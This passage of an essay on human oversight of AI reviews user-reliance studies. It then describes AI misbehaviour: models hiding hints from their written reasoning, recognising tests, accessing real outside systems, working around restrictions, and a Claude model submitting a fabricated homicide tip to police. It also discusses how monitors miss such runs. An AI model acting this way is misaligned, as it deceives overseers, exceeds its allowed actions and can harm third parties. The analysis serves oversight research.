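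By this standard, a more capable model can be worse. The paper compares two hypothetical models, one that can't do calculus at all and one that can do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a student has 100 questions of each kind. The student sees the first model fail and does all 200 alone. After seeing the second model solve a multivariable problem, the student assumes it can do the easier kind too and gives it all 200. It gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong, which are the ones the student was more likely to get right without help.

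The researchers also collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise, across 79 tasks. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. The study used models from 2024, but a stronger model could cause the same problem if its remaining errors came where people didn't expect them.

If people generalise by difficulty, an error on an easy task should put them off more than an error on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues tested this on 577 US adults, using a tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three connected boxes in a row to seven in a branching layout. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five errors,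 on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. For each task, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote the instructions. A higher bid raised the chance of getting a turn but not the price, so people did best by bidding exactly what they thought the turn was worth.

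| Errors seen in ten attempts | Expected reward if the tool kept succeeding at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Seeing more errors lowered the bids, as the researchers expected. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents from the top row to the bottom, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. People apparently adjusted their reliance much less than the tool's record warranted. The comparison is rough, because participants may have disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write good instructions.

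People bid an average of about 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.161). In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams did more to lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them. This is another case in which a change in attitude did not clearly show up in behaviour.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, but people rely on it readily because they know what it does. In this experiment the errors depended on the diagram's complexity, and the attempts ran roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. A chatbot's mistakes don't appear in such an order. The main tests also compared average bids, so they don't show whether people bid less for the kinds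 of diagram the tool had got wrong, which would have been the most useful finding.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found that users who knew how a language model produces text were worse at catching its mistakes. The researchers had expected them to be better.

The researchers recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 minutes, or 20 on request, to write a letter applying for a customer service job. Pressing the tab key brought up to five suggested continuations from a version of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The researchers had altered the software so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

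Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked. They learned, for example, that a language model generates suggestions by predicting a likely continuation of the text, and that the software filters those suggestions before displaying them.

People who saw the longer video did better on questions about the mechanism and rated the assistant as easier to use. But their letters contained more errors per word, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or gave the assistant instructions. Raters' scores for the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly either.

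Rismani and colleagues think that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. Another possibility is that the lesson was irrelevant to the task. All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, and finding a misspelt word takes attention and good English, not knowledge of language models. The explanation, like the physics of phasers in Kieras's experiment, did not help people work out what to do. The part about filtering might even have led some viewers to assume that the software had already removed the bad suggestions.

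The evidence that the explanation did harm is fairly weak. A pilot study with eight people found the opposite. Errors appeared in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned the mechanism, compared with 22 per cent for the others. In the main experiment, two thirds of those who saw the short video were native English speakers, but only 42 per cent of those who saw the long one. Statistical checks did not show that this imbalance explained the difference in results, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed such an effect. The study gives better grounds for doubting that a general lesson on language models improves oversight than for concluding that it does harm. It did not test a lesson on where this assistant went wrong, such as a warning that two suggestions in five contained an error.

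### Deciding when to let an AI answer

People can also learn about an AI by working with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", and each team chose two of them before a round. The agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. They ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

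An agent could buzz in and answer some questions by itself, and players could not check its answer first. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could cost it points. Players could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent buzzed in on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka", with a stated confidence of 90 per cent. The correct answer was "Christ", and the players immediately asked to mute the agent.

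Eight of the nine teams, the researchers estimate, scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. These teams got 79 per cent of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. But about 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment, by which time the agent might already have lost the team points, and 18 per cent came too early. The late decisions look like the inertia that Lee and Moray found with pumps.

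On other questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw both agents' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

| Who answers | Share right |
|---|---|
| The players before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
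| The players after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7% |

The teams did better than even a perfect choice between their two agents would have. This is unusual. In the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. One likely reason is that the question writers deliberately mixed material hard for AI with material hard for people, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. The players were also experts who got quick feedback.

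Players who had a right answer gave it up for an agent's wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. Players who had a wrong answer failed to switch to an agent's right one 3.9 per cent of the time, but this rose to 64.5 per cent when the other agent agreed with their wrong answer. A second agent gave players another opinion, but it also made it more likely that one of the agents would support a mistake.

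With practice, players got better at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed. Their success rate in these cases rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament, though some of that rise may reflect the questions, which had different themes in different games. Still, the players' choice of agents also roughly matched how good the agents were, especially in the tournament played in person. Players judged this from the agents' behaviour, without being told how the agents worked, much as Lee and See would expect.

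When the players and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence score to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. The sixteen agents were built by different people and their scores had no common scale, so 90 per cent from one could indicate a lower chance of being right than 80 per cent from another. When players had no answer or doubted the one they had, they took an agent's answer 96 per cent of the time, and the agents were right in 73 per cent of these cases. Relying on the agents this often was sensible, though it may look like overtrust, because the players could otherwise only guess.

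### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and agents often add a summary of what they have done. An operator can use this text as a pilot uses a mode display, to learn why the machine did something (the second of Wiener's three questions), but only if the text is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the output. A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, so the reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful.

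In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned using it. On average, it did so 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent of the time for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had changed it.

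Anthropic has been reluctant to treat a lack of remarks about testing as evidence that a model has not recognised a test. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage from the company's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to do serious harm, its output often included remarks that the situation was a test. Anthropic expected, but had not measured, that the model had also recognised the test in runs without such remarks, so it did not trust the results as a guide to what the model would do in a real situation.

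Faithful reasoning can also be mistaken. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence of this. A supervisor who read a faithful account of such reasoning could have concluded that everything was simulated. A record of the addresses the model had contacted could have shown that it was reaching real systems.

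Records of actions, sources and test results are useful because people can check them without relying on the model's account. For example, a coding agent may report that it has fixed a fault and that every test now passes. The test program's own output shows whether the tests passed, and a list of changed files shows whether the agent rewrote them. Neither record shows why the agent chose this repair, but a user can reject a bad repair without knowing the reason.

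The trivia tournaments offer some support for showing sources. In one match, an agent with 95 per cent confidence agreed with the players' answer, while another with 80 per cent confidence disagreed. The players chose the second agent's answer, which was right, because its explanation cited the text of the question. Across the tournaments, players abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues. But they were also drawn to explanations that merely contained quotations or repeated words from the question, which were not the best signs of a right answer, so a citation helps most when somebody checks that it supports the answer. The researchers observed these choices without varying the explanations, so the link between citations and better choices may have other causes.

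### A false tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers actions on real websites. The report sorts the actions into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

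Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had its Claude model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. One page had a form for information about a killing. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

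The company had the tip in its test logs from the beginning but, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

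Anthropic's staff therefore lacked the first level of situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening. A better account of the model's reasoning would not have helped while nobody was looking at that run. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver displayed "DR" for more than a day on a screen the officers weren't watching.

This is hard to fix by asking people to pay more attention, because there are so many runs. In its investigation of the security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them. Claude makes the review possible, but it is also automation that can miss things. An earlier AI search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of runs with internet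 access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

A search also finds only what its designers chose to look for. Signs of internet access are suspicious in a test that is supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they would not have made the Philadelphia run stand out, because the model in that test was meant to use real websites.

Anthropic describes most of the other behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. For someone supervising an agent, this description may be more useful than an explanation of how language models work, because they can use it to decide to check the runs in which something blocked the task. It would not have helped them find the Philadelphia run, in which nothing blocked the task.

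*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny adds that the cutoff will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company is also changing how it trains its models and moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It has built tools that blocked all the cases in the report in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

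These changes limit what the model can do, or alert a person to an action in time to respond, as Bainbridge wanted for failures too rare for anyone to watch for. None of them requires making the model's reasoning easier to follow. But a tool that blocks every known kind of failure may still miss a new one. A monitor that enforced only the written rules of the July test might have let the tip through, because the rules did not mention forms.

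In Philadelphia, the difference between filling in a form and submitting it mattered. Software can detect that difference without interpreting the model's reasoning, and it could hold each form until a person approved it. Instructions alone may not be enough, because in a separate case reported by Fortune, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Approval may also fail if an agent produces hundreds of harmless forms for every bad one, because the person approving them may stop reading.
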